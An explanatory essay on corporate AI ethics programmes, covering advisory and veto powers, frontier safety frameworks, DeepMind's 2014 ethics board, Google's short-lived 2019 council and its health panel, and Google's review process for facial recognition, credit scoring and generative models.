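# Corporate AI ethics programmes and whether they constrain the systems companies build

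## What an AI ethics programme is and what it would take to constrain a system

An AI ethics programme is the set of principles, staff, reviews and boards a company uses to judge its own work on artificial intelligence. Large technology firms began building these programmes in the late 2010s, as politicians and the public took more notice of AI products that went wrong. In 2017 Microsoft set up a committee to review new AI services, and Google and IBM did the same in 2018, according to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story published by Euronews. Companies have since extended their reviews to research, partnerships and the training of their largest models. People disagree about whether these programmes change what companies build.

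An AI ethics programme is better identified by what its people do than by whether the company uses the word "ethics". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on the website of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and found some form of the word in only 16 of them. In its 2024 articles alone, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Other firms prefer "responsible AI" or "trust".

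### The parts of a programme

Suppose a software company wants to sell hospitals an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The agent would read unpaid accounts, write to patients, offer them payment plans and pass the remaining debts to a collection agency.

At the idea stage, the company might consult its AI principles, its published statement of what its AI should do and what it will not build. Google's 2018 principles are a well-known example. Principles often contain red lines, which are uses or actions that a company says it will never allow. If this company has promised never to build AI that deceives people, someone has to decide whether a letter signed "your care team" is deceptive if no person wrote it. Some firms give early decisions of this kind to a central group. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how companies choose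 AI projects, describes teams of AI practitioners and domain experts who decide which AI concepts a company should pursue. The company loses little by rejecting an idea at this stage, and outsiders will probably never hear of the decision.

If the project goes ahead, it reaches the responsible AI team, whose job is to find and reduce harms from the company's AI systems. The team might give the agent thousands of made-up accounts that differ only in the patient's surname and compare the payment plans it offers, and might also check whether it threatens people. Engineers then fix the problems they can.

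The agent runs on a large general-purpose model, which may fall under a frontier safety framework. This is a company's published rules for testing its strongest models and for what it does when they reach set danger levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is aimed at severe risks and meant to complement the company's other safeguards. A framework like this would have almost nothing to do with the hospital's patients. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as "severe" only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and an agent that hounded sick people for money would fall far short of that. Unlike most of a programme, frameworks do have some legal backing. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under a Californian statute and a European code of practice.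 Its threshold is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

An ethics review takes place before the sale. It is an internal process that examines a project, product, contract or paper and advises or decides on it. The reviewers would read the test results and the draft contract, and might ask that a person approve every referral to the collection agency. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases, while products built on the models go through separate expert risk reviews.

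The last part is the ethics board, a standing group, internal or external, that a company asks to advise on or oversee its AI work. It might never see the hospital agent. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that the board of Axon, which sells technology to police forces, had two official meetings a year. A board on that schedule could consider the broader question of whether the company should sell AI for debt collection at all.

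### Advising, delaying and refusing

A reviewer who thinks the hospital agent is a bad idea could have one of three powers. A reviewer with the power to advise writes an opinion, and the head of the product may read it and launch anyway. A reviewer with the power to delay can hold the launch until the company has met some condition or finished some test. A reviewer with the power to refuse can block the launch unless someone higher up reverses the decision.

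Others in the company can set aside a reviewer's advice, delay or refusal. The product head can ignore advice, and an executive senior to both the reviewer and the product team can normally cut a delay short. A refusal can go up to the chief executive, and then to the board of directors, which can replace senior managers. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), a guide for makers of medical AI, cites the Software Alliance's advice that leaders should answer for "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems. This usefully makes clear who is responsible, but it also means that the reviewers do not have the final say.

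OpenAI has set out this chain of command unusually clearly. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders studies a model's test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The framework says that OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also seems to be advisory. The company's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council as "advising and partnering with" its research and product teams.

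Companies do delay projects, sometimes at a real loss. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it checked its safeguards. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that a coming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. This is decent evidence that a company can hold back its most valuable work. It is weaker evidence that reviewers can make a company stop, because managers alarmed by an incident may stop without anyone forcing them to.

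Ethics boards also refuse work. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial-recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. Euronews reported that IBM's AI ethics board declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. About 20 department leaders sat on the board, which may explain much of its ability to refuse, since a panel can turn down work more easily when its members already run the business.

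Schuett and colleagues argue that a company can go only so far in giving an external board a veto that management cannot override. The company can sign a contract that makes the board's decisions binding, but if it then ignores the board, the worst legal result is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the directors override the board, for instance by reaching the same voting majority. An internal board is even weaker, because it has no legal means of enforcing a decision and management can disband it. As of 2023, Schuett and colleagues had found only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

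Ethics boards without legal power can still put pressure on a company. Members can publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned in 2022 after the company announced, without consulting the board, that it planned to put taser-armed drones in schools. But members can resign only once, and then they are no longer there to review the next product.

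### Two meanings of "constrain"

A programme can constrain a company by limiting what it decides to build, sell or release. It can also constrain a system by limiting what the product can do once it is running. Because people use "constrain" for both, they can easily mistake success at one for success at the other.

IBM's refusal constrained the company, because there was no finished system to limit. Google's limits on the agent built into its Chrome browser, which carries out tasks on websites for the user, constrain the system itself. A second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that do not fit what the user wanted. The agent can reach only data related to its task, and a person must confirm payments and social media posts. Google decided to add these limits, but software applies them every time the agent runs.

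For agents, one especially important limit is whether anybody can stop the system. A system is interruptible if an authorised person can stop it while it is running and the system does not prevent this. (Researchers also have a formal notion of safe interruptibility, which concerns what a learning system learns from interruptions.) OpenAI tracks several risks, including "loss of control", which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

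Suppose the reviewers approve the hospital agent on condition that the hospital can halt it within a minute. Engineers still have to make that condition true. They must decide whether a halted agent finishes the letter it is writing, and what happens to the forty referrals already waiting at the collection agency or to a second copy of the agent that is working through another hospital's accounts. They need to route every action through a point where an operator can cut it off, and make sure that the agent cannot bypass that point and has no permission to restart itself. Then they have to test all of this while the agent is busy.

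A committee can contribute by demanding all of this and withholding approval until it sees the test results, but it cannot supply the stop mechanism itself. If the engineers build the mechanism badly, or do not know how to build it, a signed approval does not change how the running agent behaves. OpenAI treats approving and stopping agents as separate jobs. Agent work on its research computers needs an approved safety case, but cutting off a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop took a purpose-built system, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes. Approval also goes out of date quickly. If the company moves the agent to a newer model six months later, the reviewers have not approved the version now running.

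A company can also have a working way to stop its system and sign away the right to use it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of protests against AI systems, describes a cloud contract from May 2021 that bars the suppliers from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it because of boycott pressure. An ethics review that looked only at the technology would miss this restriction. The hospital agent could also stop perfectly on command and still be something the company should never have sold.

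### Four questions to ask of any programme

Companies organise and name their programmes so differently that comparing charts of committees is not much help. Four questions allow a fairer comparison between firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta:

1. Who could say no?
2. What could they see?
3. Who could overrule them, or rewrite the rules they applied?
4. Did any product, contract or paper change as a result?

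The second question matters because reviewers depend on the people they review for information. Members of an internal board have access to some information by default, but an external board relies on public information and what the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents, intentionally or not. A reviewer who reads a ten-page summary about the hospital agent is doing quite a different job from one who reads the letters themselves, even if both have a veto.

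The third question includes rewriting the rules because this can have the same effect as overruling someone, with less fuss. For example, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

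OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, and its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so the change was plainly not just for the company's convenience. Still, the advisory group only recommends changes to the framework, and the leadership decides on them, just as it decides on releases. A rule that management can change when it begins to restrict the company is a weaker constraint than its wording suggests, even if management changes it for good reasons.

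For the fourth question, a condition the reviewers impose counts as a change. They have changed the product if, for example, they require a person to approve each referral to the collection agency. Meeting six times and then approving the original product doesn't count, although approval may have been the right decision. One unchanged product therefore proves little, but a long run of them would be more worrying.

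### Why the public evidence is uneven

The fourth question is also the hardest to answer from outside, because refusals are less visible than failures. When a company turns down a project, the client usually wants privacy, the product has no public name, and competitors would like to know the details. Google's cloud business rejected a plan to use AI to judge borrowers' creditworthiness in October 2020. The public learned of it in September 2021, when Reuters first reported vetoes at Google, Microsoft and IBM, based on interviews with their heads of AI ethics. Those interviews are valuable, but the interviewees ran the programmes and could choose which cases to describe.

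People who see a programme fail often have a reason to talk about it. Board members resign in public, employees organise petitions, and reporters find people angry enough to talk. Press coverage therefore probably makes programmes look weaker than they are, while companies' own accounts make them look stronger. Neither source covers the projects that employees never proposed because they expected a "no". It is hard to say whether the evidence as a whole makes programmes look weaker or stronger than they are.

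Academic studies have the same problem. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and news reports, and asked, among other things, whether ethics staff had authority, whether they could escalate a concern and what happened when they did. At all four companies he found visible ethics structures that were often only advisory and lacked the authority to change strategic decisions much under competitive pressure. The finding is plausible and fits OpenAI's own description of its advisory group. But Frimpong chose companies partly because they had documented controversies or internal disputes, so a company whose reviewers prevailed without a public dispute was less likely to enter the sample. He also acknowledges that public sources don't show internal decisions. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than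 at Google or OpenAI, which could mean that Microsoft's reviews work better or only that its disagreements stay private.

Sometimes even the basic facts about a programme are in dispute. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An outsider who wants to know who at OpenAI could have said no that summer has to choose between the newspaper's account and the company's.

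## The ethics boards Google set up in 2014 and 2019

Outsiders could see even less of Google's first AI ethics board than of OpenAI's preparedness team. The board dates from January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010. The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, but they did not want a single company to control it. They spent about seven years trying to limit Google's power over their work.

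### What DeepMind's founders asked for

The ethics board is the best-documented term of Google's purchase of DeepMind. Efrati (2014) reported it on 26 January in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, published by The Information, a technology news site. Google did not confirm the board when it announced the purchase, but senior DeepMind staff later did so in public. Within ten days of Efrati's report, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one.

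DeepMind's founders seem to have given up money for a commitment to ethical AI. Alan Eustace, a former Google executive, said that Hassabis turned down a larger offer from Facebook and sold to Google on the understanding that it would develop AI ethically, according to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, made a similar point in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after the sale. Tallinn had not taken part in the negotiations, but he and Eustace were on opposite sides of the deal and their accounts agree.

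The 2014 board's powers are uncertain. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, Hodson described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Google and DeepMind signed before the sale. It reportedly gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever built any. That would be a far stronger power than most ethics boards have, but the account comes from one anonymous source, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Even if the source was right, the power covered a technology that did not exist, so the board could have met for years without using it. Google was also DeepMind's only shareholder, so it could have replaced DeepMind's directors before they enforced the agreement.

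The evidence for the ban on military use is Hassabis's own account. Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, quotes him describing the agreement's terms in the essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Hassabis negotiated the deal and should know its terms, though he also had reason to remember it as principled. Neither company appears to have published the clause. Its exact wording would matter now because Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023 (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*), and it is unclear whether a model from the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, counts as technology "coming out of DeepMind".

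### A board without public members

DeepMind would not tell the Guardian who sat on the board or what it discussed. The newspaper asked several times, and by early 2017 it had received one on-the-record answer, given in January 2016 at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," Hassabis said. He called it an internal board that dealt with confidential matters. He said its main purpose for the time being was to "educate the people on that board as to the issues", and that it had done nothing major enough to announce.

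This is a modest job for a body that supposedly controlled AGI. It also doesn't fit well with what a spokesperson told the Guardian a year later, that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI, who took a long time to catch up with the field. An internal board can have outside members, but a source close to both companies told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on this one, in which case the board was partly overseeing its own members' work.

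A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes a passage from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, about a meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The reviewer identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, a direct rival that started in December 2015. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because they had used what they heard to double-cross him. If the reviewer is right, the board had met before Hassabis spoke to the Guardian, and he had a recent reason to say little about it.

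Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defended Google's silence about its ethics board. He told the Guardian that a board concerned with the long term should care more about working well than working quickly. That is a reason to start slowly, but it doesn't explain why the members' names had to be secret. Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had a six-person ethics board whose members were publicly known.

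In October 2017 DeepMind launched a more visible body, a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted that this was not the promised board. The unit studied how AI affects society, and outside fellows, including Bostrom and the climate expert Christiana Figueres, advised its researchers. Its stated aims gave it no say over products. Natasha Lomas, a journalist at TechCrunch, questioned whether a company that profits from AI could fund impartial research on AI ethics. She also thought DeepMind should name the members of the ethics board, or at least explain why it would not.

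### The failed bid for independence

Meanwhile, the founders were trying to take DeepMind out of Google's direct control. Parmy Olson, whose book *Supremacy* tells the story, described the plan in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *The Race for AI Supremacy*. DeepMind would become a "global interest corporation", a cross between a charity and a United Nations body, and an ethics board of eminent outsiders would govern it if it ever reached AGI. DeepMind approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, and Olson says some agreed to serve. The plan would have dealt with the weakness of the 2014 arrangement, because Google would no longer have owned the company the board was supposed to protect.

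Google ended the talks in April 2021. Olson broke the news in the *Wall Street Journal*, and The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarised Google's objection that the plan made no sense after it had invested so much in DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. Hassabis told staff on a video call that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to the extract from the *Journal* in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). This board was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind's founders had wanted a board that could refuse Google. The *Journal* did not report what happened to the 2014 board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

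Hassabis told his biographer, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he changed his mind during this period. He said he first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that the safeguards would work whether or not anyone at Google behaved well. He then decided to put his energy into "real trust" and a seat "at the table", so that he could help decide safety issues as they came up. This approach has some merit, because a senior insider can hear about a plan early, argue against it before anyone has promised anything to a client, and respond to situations that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. By contrast, a board whose one major power applies to AGI can do little about a chatbot or a cloud contract.

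Turner thinks the seat has produced almost nothing. Hassabis had it when Google signed its 2026 Pentagon contract, which concerned the subject he says the founders had singled out in 2014, and the employees who objected won no binding concession. Turner grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Turner presumably did not hear everything Hassabis argued in private, so one contract does not settle whether the seat gave him influence. Hassabis's defenders would also struggle to show that it did, since influence of this kind leaves hardly any public trace.

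A person's say in decisions also depends on their job. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. Google disputed that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis may well still take part in decisions, but how much his opinion counts is largely up to Pichai.

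### The health reviewers who could publish

DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach with its health division. When it set up the division in 2016, it invited nine outsiders to examine the work and publish an annual report. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the company had wanted people who could be "angry and critical". The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients who might have acute kidney injury. Streams did not use AI at the time, and its alerts came from a standard National Health Service (NHS) algorithm. The reviewers also looked at AI research on eye scans and radiotherapy, but much of what they oversaw was a health-data project.

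The reviewers had unusually broad access. According to *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, an account by the panel's chair, Huppert, they could see anything except confidential patient data, had no duty of confidentiality and wrote their reports without DeepMind's approval. They hired a security firm to inspect everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre, and published its findings in full, including a few minor failings. When Britain's data regulator investigated how the Royal Free, a London hospital, had shared patient records with DeepMind, the reviewers commissioned their own legal opinion. DeepMind paid for it, apparently without knowing whom they had chosen. The opinion cleared DeepMind. Huppert says the regulator later did too, but found serious failings at the hospital.

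The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, against a budget of £50,000, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. Suleyman had presented the lack of pay as a sign of independence, but some reviewers could not keep working the hours unpaid. DeepMind then agreed to an annual payment of £6,157, the same as an NHS non-executive director receives, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

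The panel's nine members did not get a director's powers. Several people told Hodson that one member, Mike Bracken, had asked Suleyman for those powers and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of the exchange. Bracken quit in December 2017, concerned that the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Huppert replied that the freedom to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

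DeepMind's Streams app changed while the panel was reviewing it. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) noted that the app now warned users when they lost their wifi or phone signal. Its designers had also put three options in place of a yes/no button that asked whether the user would see a patient, which the panel's experts considered ambiguous. DeepMind's work with patients and the public, which the panel had criticised in 2017, had improved most. A good usability consultant might have caught the app's faults, but these are still more changes than anyone has publicly credited to the 2014 board.

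The panel had much less effect on DeepMind Health's relationship with Google. The reviewers could not get a clear public account of how the division would make money. In June 2018 they asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, could order the division to break its promises, or whether a new chief executive could drop them. They recommended finding ways to protect the promises from a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

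Five months later, Google's new health division absorbed DeepMind Health. Hodson learned through freedom-of-information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that turning Streams into a Google service did not let Google use the data for other products. It is therefore arguable whether Google broke the promise, but it did end the panel. Huppert wrote that some of the improvements survived, but neither of the groups that inherited the work set up anything equivalent.

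### Nine days in 2019

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after a staff revolt over a military contract called Project Maven, and wanted outside advice on the hard questions the principles raised. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council's eight members included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary.

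It is hard to tell how much the members of the 2019 council would have seen. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said at a conference that the council would review the company's projects and plans. The council's founding document (Google, 2019) was vaguer and described its role as considering "complex challenges" to inform the company's work. Walker's announcement gave the members no power to delay or refuse anything.

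The council drew protest almost at once. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that by 1 April nearly a thousand Google employees, academics and other people in the industry had signed a letter against its make-up. Much of the anger was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google added a note to the announcement saying that the council, which had apparently never met, "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending it and going "back to the drawing board".

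The protesters had more power over the council than it would ever have had over Google. They also exposed a problem DeepMind had avoided by keeping its board members' names secret. A company that promises "diverse perspectives" has to decide whose perspectives count, and once it publishes the names, people can dispute each choice. Google could have replaced a member, or asked staff and outside groups to nominate some, but closing the council was quicker.

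### Whether an outside board can hold

The 2014 board had the strongest formal veto power and the 2019 council the weakest. The health reviewers could not block a launch, but they could embarrass the company publicly. That seems to have been enough to make DeepMind fix faults it was willing to fix, but it did not stop a reorganisation that Google wanted.

Confidentiality is easier to justify than the 2014 board's history suggests. Huppert found that working without confidentiality clauses limited what the reviewers could learn. They had a right to know what went on inside DeepMind Health, but nobody could tell them what was happening at Alphabet, presumably including any plan to absorb the division. This trade-off would be sharper for a board that examined unreleased AI models, because the test results could help a competitor or a hacker. Hassabis's experience with Musk also shows the risk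 of sharing plans with people who may become rivals.

However, these are much better reasons to protect documents and discussions than to hide who the members are, what power they have or whether they have ever refused anything. A company could bind its reviewers to secrecy about a project's details and still let them publish their verdict and say whether managers followed it. DeepMind kept nearly everything private. The 2014 board may have restrained Google in ways that nobody has described, but outsiders have no grounds for giving it credit.

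The harder problem is that a company can close a board it owns. Google ended the council with a note on a web page, and the health panel ended when its division did. A charter could make closing a board more awkward, for example by giving members fixed terms, money in advance and the right to publish a final report if the board is closed, but a determined company could still do it. Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that companies cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

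Hassabis has moved some way in the same direction. In July 2026 he called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Google could lobby against such a public body but could not abolish it in a reorganisation. But the watchdog might be a poor substitute for the 2014 promise on military use if it answered to the US government, which was pressing AI companies in 2026 to accept "all lawful use" of their models.

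## How Google reviewed AI projects and research papers, 2018 to 2024

Google's employees probably did more than its ethics boards to get the company to put limits on its AI in writing. In 2018 many of them objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help military drones recognise objects. According to VentureBeat, Google gave the Pentagon its TensorFlow software while it held a Maven contract. It also planned a surveillance system like Google Earth that would let military analysts click on a building, vehicle or crowd and see everything associated with it. More than 4,000 employees signed an open letter against the work, and dozens resigned. Google published its AI principles that June.

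The protest was probably only one cause of the new policy, though VentureBeat credits the protest with it. Google began work on an ethical charter in 2017, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* also dates Gennai's work as a co-author of the principles to 2017. The protest may have determined the policy's timing and sharpened its clause on weapons.

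### What the principles ruled out

The principles begin with seven aims. Google said its AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, pass safety tests, answer to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. The seventh aim was to make the technology available for uses that fit the principles, and to limit harmful ones. Google then listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

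1. Technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help someone injure them.
3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

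The weapons and surveillance clauses, which Google has since removed, left reviewers a lot to interpret, even though they were worded as firm limits. Software that labels a truck in drone footage does not injure anyone by itself, and whether it "directly" helps someone cause an injury depends on what the drone's operator does next. It is therefore unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven. The clause on overall harm was even looser, because Google could go ahead with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) gives the full wording, which also says that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

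Google took years to work out what the surveillance clause meant, and its reviewers apparently had no framework for applying it during the first four. In 2022 Google was still exploring which international norms were relevant, with help from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), any acceptable surveillance had to be at least legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Reviewers were by then trying out a framework in which they considered the purpose of the surveillance, then who would use it, and finally safeguards such as compulsory blurring of faces.

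### How a review worked

At first, three groups carried out the reviews, as Google explained in December 2018. The Responsible Innovation team, which Gennai founded, made the initial assessments and ran the process day to day. It started with about six full-time employees. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet advised on the technology and its uses. The most difficult cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives that Google later also used to review DeepMind's work. Google also promised an external advisory group, which became the council it closed after nine days in 2019.

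Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. At intake, a team asked for advice or reviewers picked a project from the company's papers and product ideas, and the reviewers identified which principles applied. During the analysis, they weighed possible benefits and harms, consulted specialists in fields such as privacy and security, and looked for earlier decisions on similar technology. They then decided whether Google should pursue the project, but the executive council decided on projects that might affect several products. In the adjustment step, reviewers recommended tests and safeguards, sometimes after talking to outside experts, and the team changed its plans.

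Google compares its use of precedents to case law. Precedents save a team that wants to analyse faces from reopening the whole argument about facial recognition, and they make it harder for a reviewer to approve for one product what a colleague has refused for another. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, Google has described only a handful of its decisions in any detail. Reviewers also consulted fictional cases, on subjects such as deepfakes, which employees on a six-month ethics fellowship wrote to supplement the library.

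Intake was probably the weakest step. In its 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, Google still wrote that a team "can request" a review before launch, and a product manager who expected trouble had an obvious reason not to. By 2023 Google was reviewing all its generative AI projects (those that produce text, images or other content), which closed much of this gap.

By 2021 the structure had also grown. Privacy, user experience and safety specialists inside the product teams now formed the first tier. The second included the central team and separate committees for areas such as health and Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations. The executive council remained at the top. Its members came from product, research and business, so some of the people who made the final decision on a risky product stood to gain from selling it.

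### The facial recognition decision

Google has repeatedly referred to its 2018 decision not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service. The case can be followed through all four steps, with some gaps.

When it was submitted for review, the proposal was for an API that customers could build into their own software. A bank, a shop or a police force might have used it to identify people in photographs. Google's principles on unfair bias and privacy clearly applied, as did its exclusion on surveillance.

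Two public tests had already raised concerns about the accuracy of facial technology. Gender Shades, a 2018 study, found that commercial face-analysis services performed much worse on women and people of colour. Timnit Gebru, who later co-led Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote it. In the same year, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's service to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon disputed the test's accuracy. In its accounts of the decision, Google does not say how much weight its reviewers gave to either result.

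Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not offering the service until the company had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The executive council, which made the final decision, agreed and advised Cloud to focus on narrower uses.

After several years of adjustment, Google Cloud built Celebrity Recognition, a tightly restricted service for approved media and entertainment customers. BSR assessed its effects on human rights, and Cloud had to return to the council for approval before releasing it.

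This is good evidence that a review changed a product. Google gave up a business opportunity that at least one large competitor was pursuing, and later sold something much narrower. The case is less useful as a test of the council's strength, because the council endorsed a refusal that Cloud's reviewers had already proposed. Nothing in Google's account suggests that Cloud's managers were determined to go ahead, so we can't tell whether the executives would have stopped them.

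### Refusals at Google Cloud

Google's refusal of a credit-scoring project in October 2020 is a somewhat harder test, because Google Cloud wanted the business. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2021). The deal-review committee, which staff called Lemonaid, still voted unanimously against the project. Its members concluded that a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

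Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year. This time it also adopted a policy of declining every deal related to creditworthiness until Google could address the risk of bias. The head of responsible AI at Cloud, Tracy Pizzo Frey, and her counterpart in sales had both wanted a general ruling, which would help salespeople avoid spending weeks on deals that the committee would refuse.

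Google's account of the decision differs slightly from Reuters's. In its 2021 update, Google wrote that Cloud's product committee had decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed the decision in mid-2020. It also wrote that the deal committee had turned down "many" of the custom credit proposals, so a few may have gone ahead before the policy took effect. The two accounts also disagree about who sat on the deal committee. Reuters described about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while Google described four senior executives who all had to agree. Perhaps the larger group discussed each deal and the four executives decided, or perhaps the committee changed between the two accounts. Under Google's description, any one of the four could hold up a deal, at least until somebody escalated it.

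In 2020 the executive council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Cloud's product committee, nicknamed Iced Tea, then reviewed a 2015 service, already on sale, that sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The committee blocked 13 emotions that Google had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment, and considered replacing the service with one that would only describe movements such as a frown or a smile. Precedent seems to have worked here as Google intended, since the council's general ruling led a lower committee to reconsider a particular product.

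The people who ran the reviews chose these examples, but the details are specific enough to be convincing, and the examples include work that Google expected to be valuable.

### Holding back generative models

Google's reviewers also slowed its early generative AI. In 2021 the executive council considered large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can generate text themselves. It decided that research could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch such a model without a full review. By late 2022 one of these models, LaMDA, had been through eleven reviews.

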